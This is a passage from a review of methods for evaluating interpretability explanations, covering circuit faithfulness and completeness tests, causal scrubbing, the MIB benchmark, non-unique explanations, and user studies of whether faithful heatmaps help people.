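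Kadu and colleagues then fixed their criteria in advance and repeated the test on 24 new prompts built from eight sentence templates. For all eight templates, the contrast was below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the full range over which the Name Mover's effect varied. Both limits were fairly generous, since the first was more than ten times the earlier median and the second was roughly 6.5% of the typical effect, given that the full range had been about 6.5 times that effect. A planned comparison with heads that have no known role in the task was inconclusive because most of their contrasts were too close to rounding error. The plan required every criterion to pass, so they still call the overall result exploratory.

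For this pair of head types, the result supports reusing the Name Mover's measured effect after an S-Inhibition Head changes. Vig and colleagues had found something similar for gender bias, where the summed effects of separate interventions on attention heads differed from their joint effect by at most 11.3%. But S-Inhibition Heads are supposed to act mainly by changing where the Name Mover attends and therefore what it writes. Kadu and colleagues bypassed this mechanism by setting the Name Mover's output themselves. Their test shows that the rest of the network combines the two outputs almost additively, which is easier to believe because both heads add their outputs to the same residual stream and only a few layers follow.

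This result could not have been predicted from the single patches. Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic model to the single-patch results and used it to predict the contrasts, but its median error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for guessing 0. Guessing 0 everywhere would miss the Backup Name Movers, which contribute little while the Name Movers work and a great deal once the Name Movers stop working. Each pair of heads therefore needs its own test. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs, and testing them all would still miss interactions among three or more heads.

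## Intervention tests of a whole circuit

A complete mechanistic explanation identifies the components that produce a behaviour and describes what each one contributes. Patching heads one at a time can't fully test such an explanation, because Kadu and colleagues showed that single patches can miss interactions between heads. Researchers therefore also test the whole circuit by leaving its components alone, replacing the activations of everything else in the model, and measuring how much of the behaviour remains.

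### Keeping the circuit and replacing the rest

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for identifying indirect objects by replacing the output of each attention head outside the circuit with that head's average output on sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. These averages preserve what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, but remove the information about which name occurred twice.

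Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic methods, define a circuit's faithfulness as the share of the full model's performance that it recovers:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

Here m is the average logit difference between the right and wrong answers, and the empty circuit is the model with every component replaced. If the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, −0.5 for the empty circuit and 3.1 for the proposed circuit, faithfulness is (3.1 + 0.5) / (3.5 + 0.5), or 0.9. The value can exceed 1 if the circuit omits components that lower the logit difference.

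Wang and colleagues used a simpler version that doesn't subtract the empty circuit's score. Their circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance. Its 26 heads account for 1.1% of the possible pairs of a head and a word position. However, the 87% is the performance of the 26 heads and all the MLPs together, because the experiment left every MLP in place. The model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

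### Completeness and minimality

A simpler circuit scored even better, coming within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. It left out the Backup Name Movers and two Negative Name Movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. A researcher judging by faithfulness alone would have to prefer this circuit, even though it omits heads that affect the answer. Wang and colleagues therefore added two more criteria.

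A circuit is complete if it keeps behaving like the full model when the experimenter damages both in the same way. For any set of components K within the circuit, the experimenter removes K from the circuit and from the model and compares their average logit differences, F:

incompleteness = |F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

A circuit is minimal if, for every component in it, there is some set K of other components in the circuit such that removing the component after removing K changes F substantially.

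Suppose a model has two identical routes to the answer, A and B. Either route alone produces a logit difference of 4, and removing both reduces it to 0.

| Proposed circuit | Shortfall from the full model | Largest incompleteness | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| A, B and an unused head | 0 | 0 | No |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful. But removing A from the first circuit leaves nothing, while removing A from the model leaves B, which still gives the answer. In the second circuit, the parts of A look unnecessary until B is removed, so the minimality test lets the experimenter remove other components first.

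A full test of completeness would try every possible K, but the number of sets doubles with each extra head. Wang and colleagues instead tried random sets and whole classes of heads, such as all the Name Movers. The 26-head circuit did well on these, and the simpler circuit did badly. They then built sets one head at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible. On these sets, the 26-head circuit's incompleteness reached 3.09, nearly the model's entire logit difference, and the simpler circuit did about as badly. The published circuit is therefore incomplete by their own criterion, as they acknowledge.

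The circuit did better on minimality, since every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value for some choice of K, though that is a low threshold. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tested six published circuits and found that two could lose 20% of their connections with little effect on how well they approximated the model.

### Testing what a component means

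Faithfulness, completeness and minimality concern which components belong to a circuit, so the scores would be the same even if Wang and colleagues had misunderstood what every head does. Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing also test the proposed meaning of a component, because the experimenter uses that meaning to predict the effect of replacing the component's activation.

Interchange interventions come from the theory of causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) develop in *Causal Abstraction*. The researcher writes the explanation as an algorithm and matches each variable to a part of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part.

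Mueller and colleagues illustrate the test with a model that adds two-digit numbers. Suppose the hypothesis is that one component represents whether the units digits add up to ten or more, so that the model must carry a 1, and represents nothing else. The experimenter tests it on 17 + 25, which needs a carry, using 30 + 47, which doesn't:

1. Run the algorithm on 17 + 25, but set the carry to its value for 30 + 47, which is 0. The algorithm now gives 32 instead of 42.
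2. Run the model on 30 + 47 and save the component's activation.
3. Run the model on 17 + 25 with the saved activation in place, and check whether it also answers 32.

An answer of 42 would suggest that the model doesn't use this component to carry. An answer of 37 would suggest that the component holds the whole sum of the units digits, which is 7 for 30 + 47. Ordinary patching would show only that the component affects the answer, but here the hypothesis has to predict the new answer. The experimenter repeats the test on many pairs of sums, and the share of answers that match the prediction is the interchange intervention accuracy. The experimenter has to choose the pairs carefully, because two random sums have the same carry about half the time, and then an unused component would pass.

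Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) proposed causal scrubbing in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. It uses the hypothesis in the opposite way, to predict which replacements should make no difference:

1. For 17 + 25, replace the component's activation with one from another sum that needs a carry, such as 48 + 36.
2. Replace activations that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with activations from sums chosen at random.
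3. Treat the component's own inputs in the same way. If it should depend only on the units digits, the information it receives about the tens digits can come from yet another sum.
4. Check whether the model still answers 42.

If the component held the whole sum of the units digits, the replacement would bring in 14 instead of 12, and the model might answer 44. The second step tests whether the carry travels through this component. An unused component would pass the first step, because replacing it changes nothing. In the second step, however, the carry would have to travel through another component, whose activation now comes from a random sum, so the model would often get the tens digit wrong.

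Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a series of posts on the method, describes using it to refine accounts of how a small language model continues repeated sequences and how another model checks parentheses. The full test takes a lot of computation because each route from the input to the output needs its own replacements, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, say the full test is often intractable and leave it out of their experiments.

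Both tests can reject a wrong hypothesis but can't suggest a better one. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss the actual structure.

### Scores that depend on the replacement method

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then retested the indirect-object circuit using alternative procedures that looked equally reasonable. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by replacing whole heads. When Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections at the word positions the circuit specifies, which best matches the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%. Scores were lower when they used activations from single sentences instead of averages, or replaced activations at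 every position.

The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%, but calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gives their circuit a substantially higher score. Scores for individual sentences also varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore average near 100% while overshooting on some sentences and failing on others.

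The circuit also did better on sentences that mention the right answer second, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", than on those that mention it first. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for circuits that an automated method found in GPT-2. Their scores depended more on the sentences used for the test than on those used to find the circuit. A circuit found on answer-second sentences scored 0.12 on sentences of that kind and −0.25 on answer-first sentences. A circuit found on answer-first sentences scored 0.20 on answer-second sentences and −0.12 on answer-first ones.

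Even when a model's mechanism is known, there may be no neutral way to choose the replacement activation. Miller and colleagues studied tiny transformers that a compiler had produced from written programs. One computes the share of characters so far that are the letter x. It has a connection that carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection is left out of the circuit, but it is included if the replacement is zeros, because they remove the position information. Earlier researchers had tested three automated search methods against the circuit defined by zeros, although the methods themselves used activations from other inputs, and none fully recovered it. Versions of all three methods that worked with individual connections perfectly recovered the circuit defined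 by activations from other inputs.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the replacement method is part of the task's definition. Zeros suit a circuit meant to explain why GPT-2 outputs a name at all, and averages suit one meant to explain which name it outputs. This partly solves the problem, but it doesn't justify choices such as the order of averaging, which have little to do with the task.

### The MIB benchmark

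Mueller and colleagues built MIB to let researchers compare methods under fixed conditions. It supplies the inputs, the replacements and the scores for four tasks: identifying indirect objects, doing arithmetic, answering simple multiple-choice questions and answering school science questions. Anyone can submit a method, which the organisers score on private test data.

One part of the MIB benchmark scores methods for finding circuits. Each method produces circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and MIB plots their faithfulness against their size. The area under this curve is larger for methods that find components which help the model do the task. The area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, called the circuit-model distance, is closer to 0, the best score, for methods whose circuits reproduce what the model does, including the effects of components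 such as the Negative Name Movers.

Patching each connection separately to measure its effect takes too long in large models. Attribution patching uses the gradient to estimate all the effects at once, and a version with integrated gradients improves the estimate by averaging over several steps. The table gives the distance for the indirect-object task in two models. The last column comes from a model that the researchers trained to use a known circuit, and shows how well each method ranks the true connections above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

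| Method | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| With integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |

Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best overall. Patching each connection separately measures its exact effect, but this method did worse than random scores on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they had run it on too few examples, and note that the separate effects of connections may not predict the effect of changing many together. Methods that used the same kind of replacement as the test had an advantage, as one would expect from Miller and colleagues' results.

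The distance barely reflects how well small circuits work, because it weights every part of the size range equally. Circuits with less than 5% of the connections make up only a twentieth of the range, so a method can score close to 0 even if its smallest circuits, which people would find easiest to study, work badly.

The other part of MIB uses interchange interventions to test methods for locating a variable, such as the carry in addition. Distributed alignment search, which trains directions to match the algorithm, did best. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to rewrite activations as a few active features that people may be able to name. Their features did no better than the model's individual units. When Gemma-2 answered science questions, for example, the best accuracy for the variable representing the right answer's position was 88% with alignment search, 80% with individual units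 and 70% with autoencoder features.

No method found good evidence of a carry in addition. Accuracy was at chance in Gemma-2 and reached at most 65% in Llama-3.1. These models may not use a carry, which is plausible given Anthropic's account of Claude adding by parallel paths, or they may represent it in a form the methods could not detect. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports later gains on both parts of MIB. Combining several methods improved the search for circuits, and more flexible, non-linear methods substantially improved the search for variables.

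### Several explanations that pass the same test

Even with fixed conditions, more than one explanation may get a perfect score. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

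Eighty-five different circuits each computed XOR perfectly on their own. Reading each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, gave an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit. A separate search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched their variables. It found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

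One neuron can be interpreted in several ways. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. If the researcher counts anything above 0.5 as "on", the neuron computes OR, but if the threshold is 1.5, it computes AND. Both descriptions are correct about the neuron's activations, but they lead to different accounts of the algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for those that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for those that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and their neurons, and none had exactly one interpretation of its circuits.

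Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they address the same behaviour with the same method but give different algorithms or locations. By this definition, a circuit is incompatible with a slightly larger one that contains it, although most researchers would treat them as versions of one explanation. Tests of minimality and completeness would eliminate some of the 85 circuits, but they would not determine how to interpret the neurons. The perfect matches for two different algorithms are also harder to dismiss.

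Larger models may have fewer alternative explanations. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline stopped being statistically significant after four gates. But the final layers of a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, still contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can run such a count on a language model. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem of multiple explanations disappears in larger models needs to show why.

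### Maps that do the computing themselves

Interchange interventions require a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search uses a linear map, which amounts to choosing directions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map can be any function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm perfectly.

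The addition example shows why. Suppose an untrained network can't add, but its activations differ for every pair of numbers. A flexible enough map can recover 17 and 25 from the activations and compute the carry itself. When the experimenter sets the carry to 0, the map can choose an activation that makes the network output 32. The network passes the test although the map did the arithmetic. The proof needs little more than this example's two assumptions, that different inputs produce different activations and that some activation produces each possible output.

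Sutter and colleagues confirmed this in practice. With flexible maps, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the indirect-object task. Very small trained models that can't do the task also matched the algorithm. This casts some doubt on the gains from non-linear methods on MIB, because part of the improvement could come from the map.

Requiring a linear map avoids this result, but researchers have found concepts that models seem to represent non-linearly, which a linear map could miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. They found that simpler maps were enough as training progressed, so the complexity required may be informative. An untrained network can also serve as a control, like a placebo explanation in a user study. If the same kind of map does equally well on random weights, its success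 on the trained model is not evidence of what the model learned in training.

### Restrictions, assumptions and guarantees

One reply to non-uniqueness is that a good explanation need not be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues accept that researchers could judge explanations by whether they help to predict or control a model, and note that Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search partly on these grounds. Researchers who take this position give up the claim that their explanation is the only correct account of the computation. That may not matter to an engineer, but it would matter to an auditor checking whether a model uses a protected characteristic if two equally successful accounts disagreed about it.

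Researchers who want a unique explanation can restrict the candidates, for example by allowing only linear maps, fixing the locations in advance, or preferring the smallest circuit. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing by size alone still left more than one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra component is a good reason to reject an alternative. They suggest requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states, or requiring a causal justification for whatever it leaves out.

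Any such restriction is an assumption about the model, and the conclusion holds only if the assumption does. Researchers face the same problem with individual features. They often select a feature because it tends to be active when a behaviour occurs, and then intervene on it to change the behaviour. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that such activation data generally can't establish the size or even the direction of the intervention's effect. Two models can agree on every observed activation and still respond differently when an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which they had never varied. Telling the models apart requires further evidence or an assumption that rules one of them out.

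The gradient shows what a particular small change to a known model will do. When Guo, Li and Chen set single features to zero, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91–97% of cases where the output changed, compared with 17–35% for a linear regression on the observed data. But the gradient doesn't determine which algorithm describes the whole network.

Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) addresses a separate weakness: researchers usually report a score without saying how uncertain it is. Asiaee's method requires them to state which inputs and interventions the score covers, then puts confidence limits around the average score. Ordinary limits assume that the researcher chose the number of tests in advance, so a researcher who checks the results repeatedly and stops when the score looks good will overstate it too often. Asiaee instead uses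 confidence sequences, which remain valid however often the researcher checks. The researcher can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as the calculation gives those results correspondingly less weight.

Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads on the indirect-object task by restoring their activations in a corrupted run. On average, each circuit recovered 96% or 97% of the original behaviour. Certifying a recovery of at least 95% with 95% confidence took 357 tests for the 13-head circuit and 840 for the 3-head circuit.

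The result for three heads shows that a circuit can meet such a guarantee and still omit most of the mechanism. Those heads are the Name Movers, and restoring them also brings back the work of earlier heads, as with the neuron that predicts "Prize" after "Nobel Peace". Recovery can therefore be nearly complete even when the circuit leaves those earlier heads out. Asiaee also limits each score to between 0 and 1, which makes the average easier to certify but removes the overshoots that concerned Miller and colleagues.

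The choice of interventions can also change the result. Asiaee took a network that recognises handwritten digits and removed half the units in one layer. Asiaee then swapped some of the remaining units' activations with those from another image, in both the original network and the reduced one. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best reduced network agreed with the original 99% of the time. When the chance was 50%, it agreed 69% of the time. Asiaee states that the method solves the problem of estimating a score, not that of identifying the right causal structure. A precise score for one explanation doesn't rule out the alternatives that Méloux and colleagues found.

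### Whether a person can use the circuit

None of these tests requires anyone to understand the circuit. If Wang and colleagues had numbered their heads instead of calling them Name Movers and S-Inhibition Heads, the circuit's faithfulness, completeness and minimality would be the same. MIB takes account of a circuit's size, but a reader might follow twenty components with clear roles more easily than five with obscure ones. Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions test the roles proposed for components, but a computer program checks the resulting predictions, so an algorithm too long for anyone to follow could still pass. Even a perfect score would not show that a developer could use the circuit to predict or correct the model's next mistake. Testing that requires giving people the circuit and measuring what they can do with it.

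## Studies that compare faithfulness with what people understand

An explanation's faithfulness does not reliably predict its usefulness, so researchers who test only the easier one to measure may be wrong about the other. People may do better with an explanation that misdescribes the model, and they may gain nothing from one that describes it accurately.

### Inferring faithfulness from better decisions

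Jacovi and Goldberg deny that better decisions are evidence of faithfulness. Their imagined system, which highlights content words when the model is right and punctuation when it is wrong, helps users without being faithful. The argument behind it runs as follows:

1. Users do well by accepting the model's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones.
2. They accept an answer more readily when its explanation looks convincing.
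3. If explanations look even slightly more convincing when the model is right, users will therefore do better.
4. Explanations can have this property without describing what the model computes.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that users' performance is unrelated to faithfulness, and that researchers should not use it to evaluate faithfulness. They also reject asking people to judge faithfulness directly, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. This second argument applies to ratings but not to performance experiments, where nobody has to judge the explanation, so the case against performance experiments depends on the four steps.

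The steps establish only that a gain in performance does not prove faithfulness, which is weaker than the conclusion. A result is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose that faithful heatmaps helped users in 60% of experiments and unfaithful ones in 30%. A gain would then double the odds that a heatmap was faithful. If both figures were 60%, a gain would be no evidence of faithfulness. The imagined system shows only that the figure for unfaithful heatmaps is above zero. How far above depends on the task and on what the comparison group sees.

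Jacovi and Goldberg's warning concerns people who use a model's advice to make decisions. They also describe forward simulation as a way to check whether an explanation matches the model's decisions. Their imagined system could pass some versions of that test too. A participant who has noticed the pattern and sees a clearly positive review with a highlighted full stop can infer that the model got the review wrong and correctly predict "negative". But if the experimenter shows heatmaps only during learning, not during the test, having seen random punctuation marks highlighted can't help anyone predict the model's output for a new review.

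### Random heatmaps and fake hotel reviews

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) describes an experiment that included heatmaps that were unfaithful by design. Crowd workers had to tell genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from fake ones that other crowd workers had written. The AI was a classifier that adds up a weight for each word. It was right on 87% of the test reviews, while people alone did hardly better than guessing.

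Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews. One group saw only the classifier's answer. A second group also saw a heatmap of the ten words with the largest weights. Because the model was so simple, this heatmap accurately showed what most influenced its answers, but not whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "fake". A third group saw the answer with ten words highlighted at random, as a placebo explanation.

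People who saw only the answer were right 61.9% of the time, and the real heatmaps raised this to 72.5%. In the reanalysis by Guo and colleagues, real heatmaps improved accuracy by 10 points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13) and random ones by 7 points (3 to 10). Random heatmaps, which have no faithful content, therefore gave about two-thirds of the benefit.

The overlap between the two intervals does not show that the heatmaps were equally good. Guo and colleagues measured both gains against the same group, so sampling error in that group cancels out when the two heatmap groups are compared. If all the groups varied by about the same amount, the published intervals imply that real heatmaps had an advantage of 3 percentage points, with an interval from roughly 0 to 6. The data are compatible with no advantage and with one nearly as large as the gain from random heatmaps.

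Random words have no connection with whether the classifier is right, so the mechanism that Jacovi and Goldberg describe can't explain why random heatmaps helped. A simpler explanation is that any heatmap made people follow the AI more often, and the AI was much better at the task than they were. If someone follows an AI that is 87% accurate on a share *t* of the reviews, regardless of whether it is right, their expected accuracy is 0.87*t* + 0.13(1 − *t*). This formula comes close to the observed results:

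| Shown with the AI's answer | How often people followed the AI | Accuracy expected from following alone | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real heatmap | 78.7% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Random heatmap | 73.4% | 67.3% | About 69% |

Following the AI accounts for all but one or two points of the accuracy in both groups, and for the whole advantage of real heatmaps over random ones.

Lai and Tan found that people followed the AI significantly more often with real heatmaps than with random ones, and inferred that the real ones had more than a placebo effect. The heatmaps' content mattered, but perhaps only because the real ones looked more convincing. People with real heatmaps were not clearly better at telling good advice from bad. The difference between how often people followed the AI's right answers and its wrong ones was statistically significant with random heatmaps but not with real ones.

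Simply stating the AI's accuracy had much the same effect as showing a heatmap. Telling people that the AI was about 87% accurate raised their own accuracy to 74.6%. Even when people were falsely told that it was only about 50% accurate, they followed it more and did better than people who were told nothing about its accuracy.

Jacovi and Goldberg's advice is sound for this task. People could improve their performance just by relying more on the AI, so a gain is very weak evidence of faithfulness. It would be better evidence if people and the AI were about equally accurate, as in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, because just following the AI more often would not help. On such a task, a gain over random heatmaps would be harder to explain unless the real heatmaps contained useful information.

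Lai and Tan also showed participants the real heatmap without the AI's answer, so they could not simply follow that answer. Accuracy rose only slightly. During training, one participant noticed many highlighted uses of "my" and "I" in a fake review, and looked for those words afterwards. This participant had learned something from the heatmap, but Lai and Tan suspect that people might not have gained at all without the three training reviews.

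### Formal scores and performance with images

Whether faithfulness implies usefulness matters more in practice, because researchers often publish formal scores for an explanation method without running a user study. Several teams have checked whether methods that score well also help people.

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. About half judged everyday categories from ImageNet, and the others judged dog breeds. The network was right on a third of the photographs and wrong on another third, and the researchers had altered the rest to fool it. Everyone saw the network's label and confidence. Some also saw a heatmap from one of two popular methods, Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, while others saw three photographs from the predicted category that the network represented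 similarly to the one being judged.

On ImageNet, people were right 72.4% of the time without an explanation, 72.6% with Grad-CAM and 73.9% with Extremal Perturbation. Another group saw heatmaps from a separate program that highlights whatever object stands out, without using the network. They were right 72.1% of the time, which was not significantly different from the results with the other heatmaps. People who saw the similar photographs did best, at 76.1%.

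On dog breeds, which most participants did not know well, accuracy fell from 61.7% without an explanation to 56.7% with Extremal Perturbation and 57.2% with similar photographs. Both falls were statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues observed that a heatmap often marks much of the dog's body without picking out the feature that distinguishes the breed. They repeated the ImageNet task with 11 machine-learning researchers, who were right 76.7% of the time with similar photographs and 68.0% with Grad-CAM. These groups, of five and six people, are too small to support a firm conclusion.

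Nguyen and colleagues tested whether formal scores predicted these results. They measured how well each heatmap matched a box that people had drawn around the object, then correlated these scores with participants' accuracy on the same photographs. The correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.22. Participants often decided correctly even when the heatmap was in the wrong place, probably because they could recognise the object themselves.

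This is good evidence against using such boxes to predict usefulness, but it does not test faithfulness, because a correct heatmap can fall outside the box, as in Petsiuk and colleagues' example of the road beneath a car. The correlations may also understate the true relation, because some combinations of photograph and heatmap had only two judges, and accuracy based on two answers is very noisy.

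Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used a score meant to measure faithfulness, based on the deletion curve. They recruited 1,150 people and analysed data from about 240 for each of three tasks, or roughly 30 per condition. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps. Because they had no advice to follow and no heatmap during the test, they could improve only by learning something about the classifier.

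In one task, the classifier used the background, such as snow or grass, to tell huskies from wolves. In another, the classifier distinguished two families of leaves that most people can't tell apart by shape. The third classifier was meant to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes but often confused them. Colin and colleagues defined utility as participants' accuracy with heatmaps divided by accuracy without them, averaged over the three rounds, so values above 1 mean that the heatmaps helped.

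| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The uninformative control marked visually conspicuous areas without using the classifier. It didn't help on any task, whereas the random heatmaps on hotel reviews had raised accuracy by 7 points. Grad-CAM's gain on huskies and wolves is therefore fairly strong evidence that its heatmaps correctly showed that the classifier was using the background. Jacovi and Goldberg's conclusion holds much better for experiments on advice than for prediction tests like this one.

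However, methods with higher faithfulness scores did not tend to be more useful. On the two tasks where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods were among the most faithful by the deletion score. Colin and colleagues warn that focusing on the score may even make explanations less useful. Their data can't establish that, because each task compared only six methods, and a correlation across six points has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. No method helped on the fox task, so the differences in utility there were probably noise. The safest reading is that nobody could have used the score to choose the best heatmap for these participants.

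Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps fail on foxes because they show which part of an image the classifier uses but not which feature of that part. A highlighted ear doesn't reveal whether the classifier responds to the ear's shape, width or colour. The researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that heatmaps helped less when the regions were more alike. This fits their explanation, but they had only three tasks, so anything else that made the foxes difficult would produce much the same pattern.

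In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found that heatmaps taught people about some of the image features that a network responds to, but gave them very little help in predicting its output for new images. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used heatmaps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to an image classifier. The researchers roughly knew the answer from how they had trained each classifier. Participants were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. A review of such experiments, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), found that other kinds of explanation usually outperformed heatmaps.

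In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of evaluating heatmaps. According to a summary in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the study tested three heatmap methods on ImageNet using people's own ratings, tasks that measured people's understanding, and formal scores. Which method came out best depended on the kind of evaluation.

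People's preferences are not a good guide to faithfulness either. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of explanations from 24 people and trained a network to predict them. For each photograph, they then selected the explanation with the highest predicted rating. These had an average faithfulness correlation of 0.063, compared with 0.058 for all methods. They conclude that choosing explanations people like can be done without reducing faithfulness, but both values are so close to zero that the explanations had little faithfulness to lose. When they adjusted heatmaps to maximise the predicted rating alone, the heatmaps began to mark irrelevant areas and miss relevant ones.

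### Setting correctness directly

Comparing existing methods can't isolate the effect of faithfulness. Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad heatmaps also differ in sharpness, complexity and how much of the image they cover, and any of these could affect what people learn. The methods' formal scores may also be too close for a study to detect a difference in people's performance. When the task uses familiar images, people can make up for a poor heatmap by looking at the picture.

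Baer and colleagues avoided these problems by constructing the explanations themselves. According to them, researchers in earlier experiments of this kind compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones, for example in identifying birds, and measured people's decisions with the AI's help. Wrong explanations made those decisions worse, but perhaps because people lost trust in the AI and not because they misunderstood it. Baer and colleagues instead varied correctness in steps and asked people to predict the AI's output.

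The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw curves that wandered up and down at random. Each curve had a peak or valley added at a random position, 30 points wide in a series of 200. The supposed AI assigned a curve to Class A if the added feature was a peak and to Class B if it was a valley. The random part of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the heatmap to tell which feature determined the class. The heatmap showed where that feature was but not the class, so participants still had to examine the curve there.

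Baer and colleagues made heatmaps less correct by shifting them sideways. In the 85% condition, 85% of the highlighted area covered the added feature and the rest covered the stretch next to it. The colours, smoothness and general appearance stayed the same. Each participant saw heatmaps at only one level of correctness. They practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each one, then predicted its answers for 20 more with the heatmap still visible but no feedback.

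| Correctness of heatmap | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Number who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Accuracy was .146 lower with heatmaps that were 70% correct than with fully correct ones, and .165 lower with heatmaps that were 55% correct. Both differences were statistically significant. Because the researchers assigned people to conditions at random and changed only the position of the heatmap, its correctness must have caused the difference. None of the studies that compared existing methods could support that conclusion.

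The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Accuracy was .066 lower at 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from .148 lower to .017 higher. Baer and colleagues had decided in advance that a loss of .10, or two more mistakes in 20 predictions, was large enough to matter. The interval includes both larger losses and no loss. The researchers think existing methods could plausibly differ by about as much as 85% and 100%, so a developer who makes a heatmap slightly more faithful still doesn't know whether users will benefit.

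Between 70% and 55%, accuracy fell by only .019, and the researchers could rule out a loss of .10. They see this as a sign of a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%, below which further errors make little difference. But guessing gives an accuracy of .50, and people at 70% were only .044 above that, so they could have lost another .10 only if worse heatmaps actively misled them. The estimated losses from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70% were also similar, at .066 and .081. A steady decline that stops when people are guessing would fit these results about as well as a threshold in how much error people can tolerate.

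Participants' scores were also split in a way the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while many others did little better than chance. With heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

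### Predicting the AI and knowing its rule

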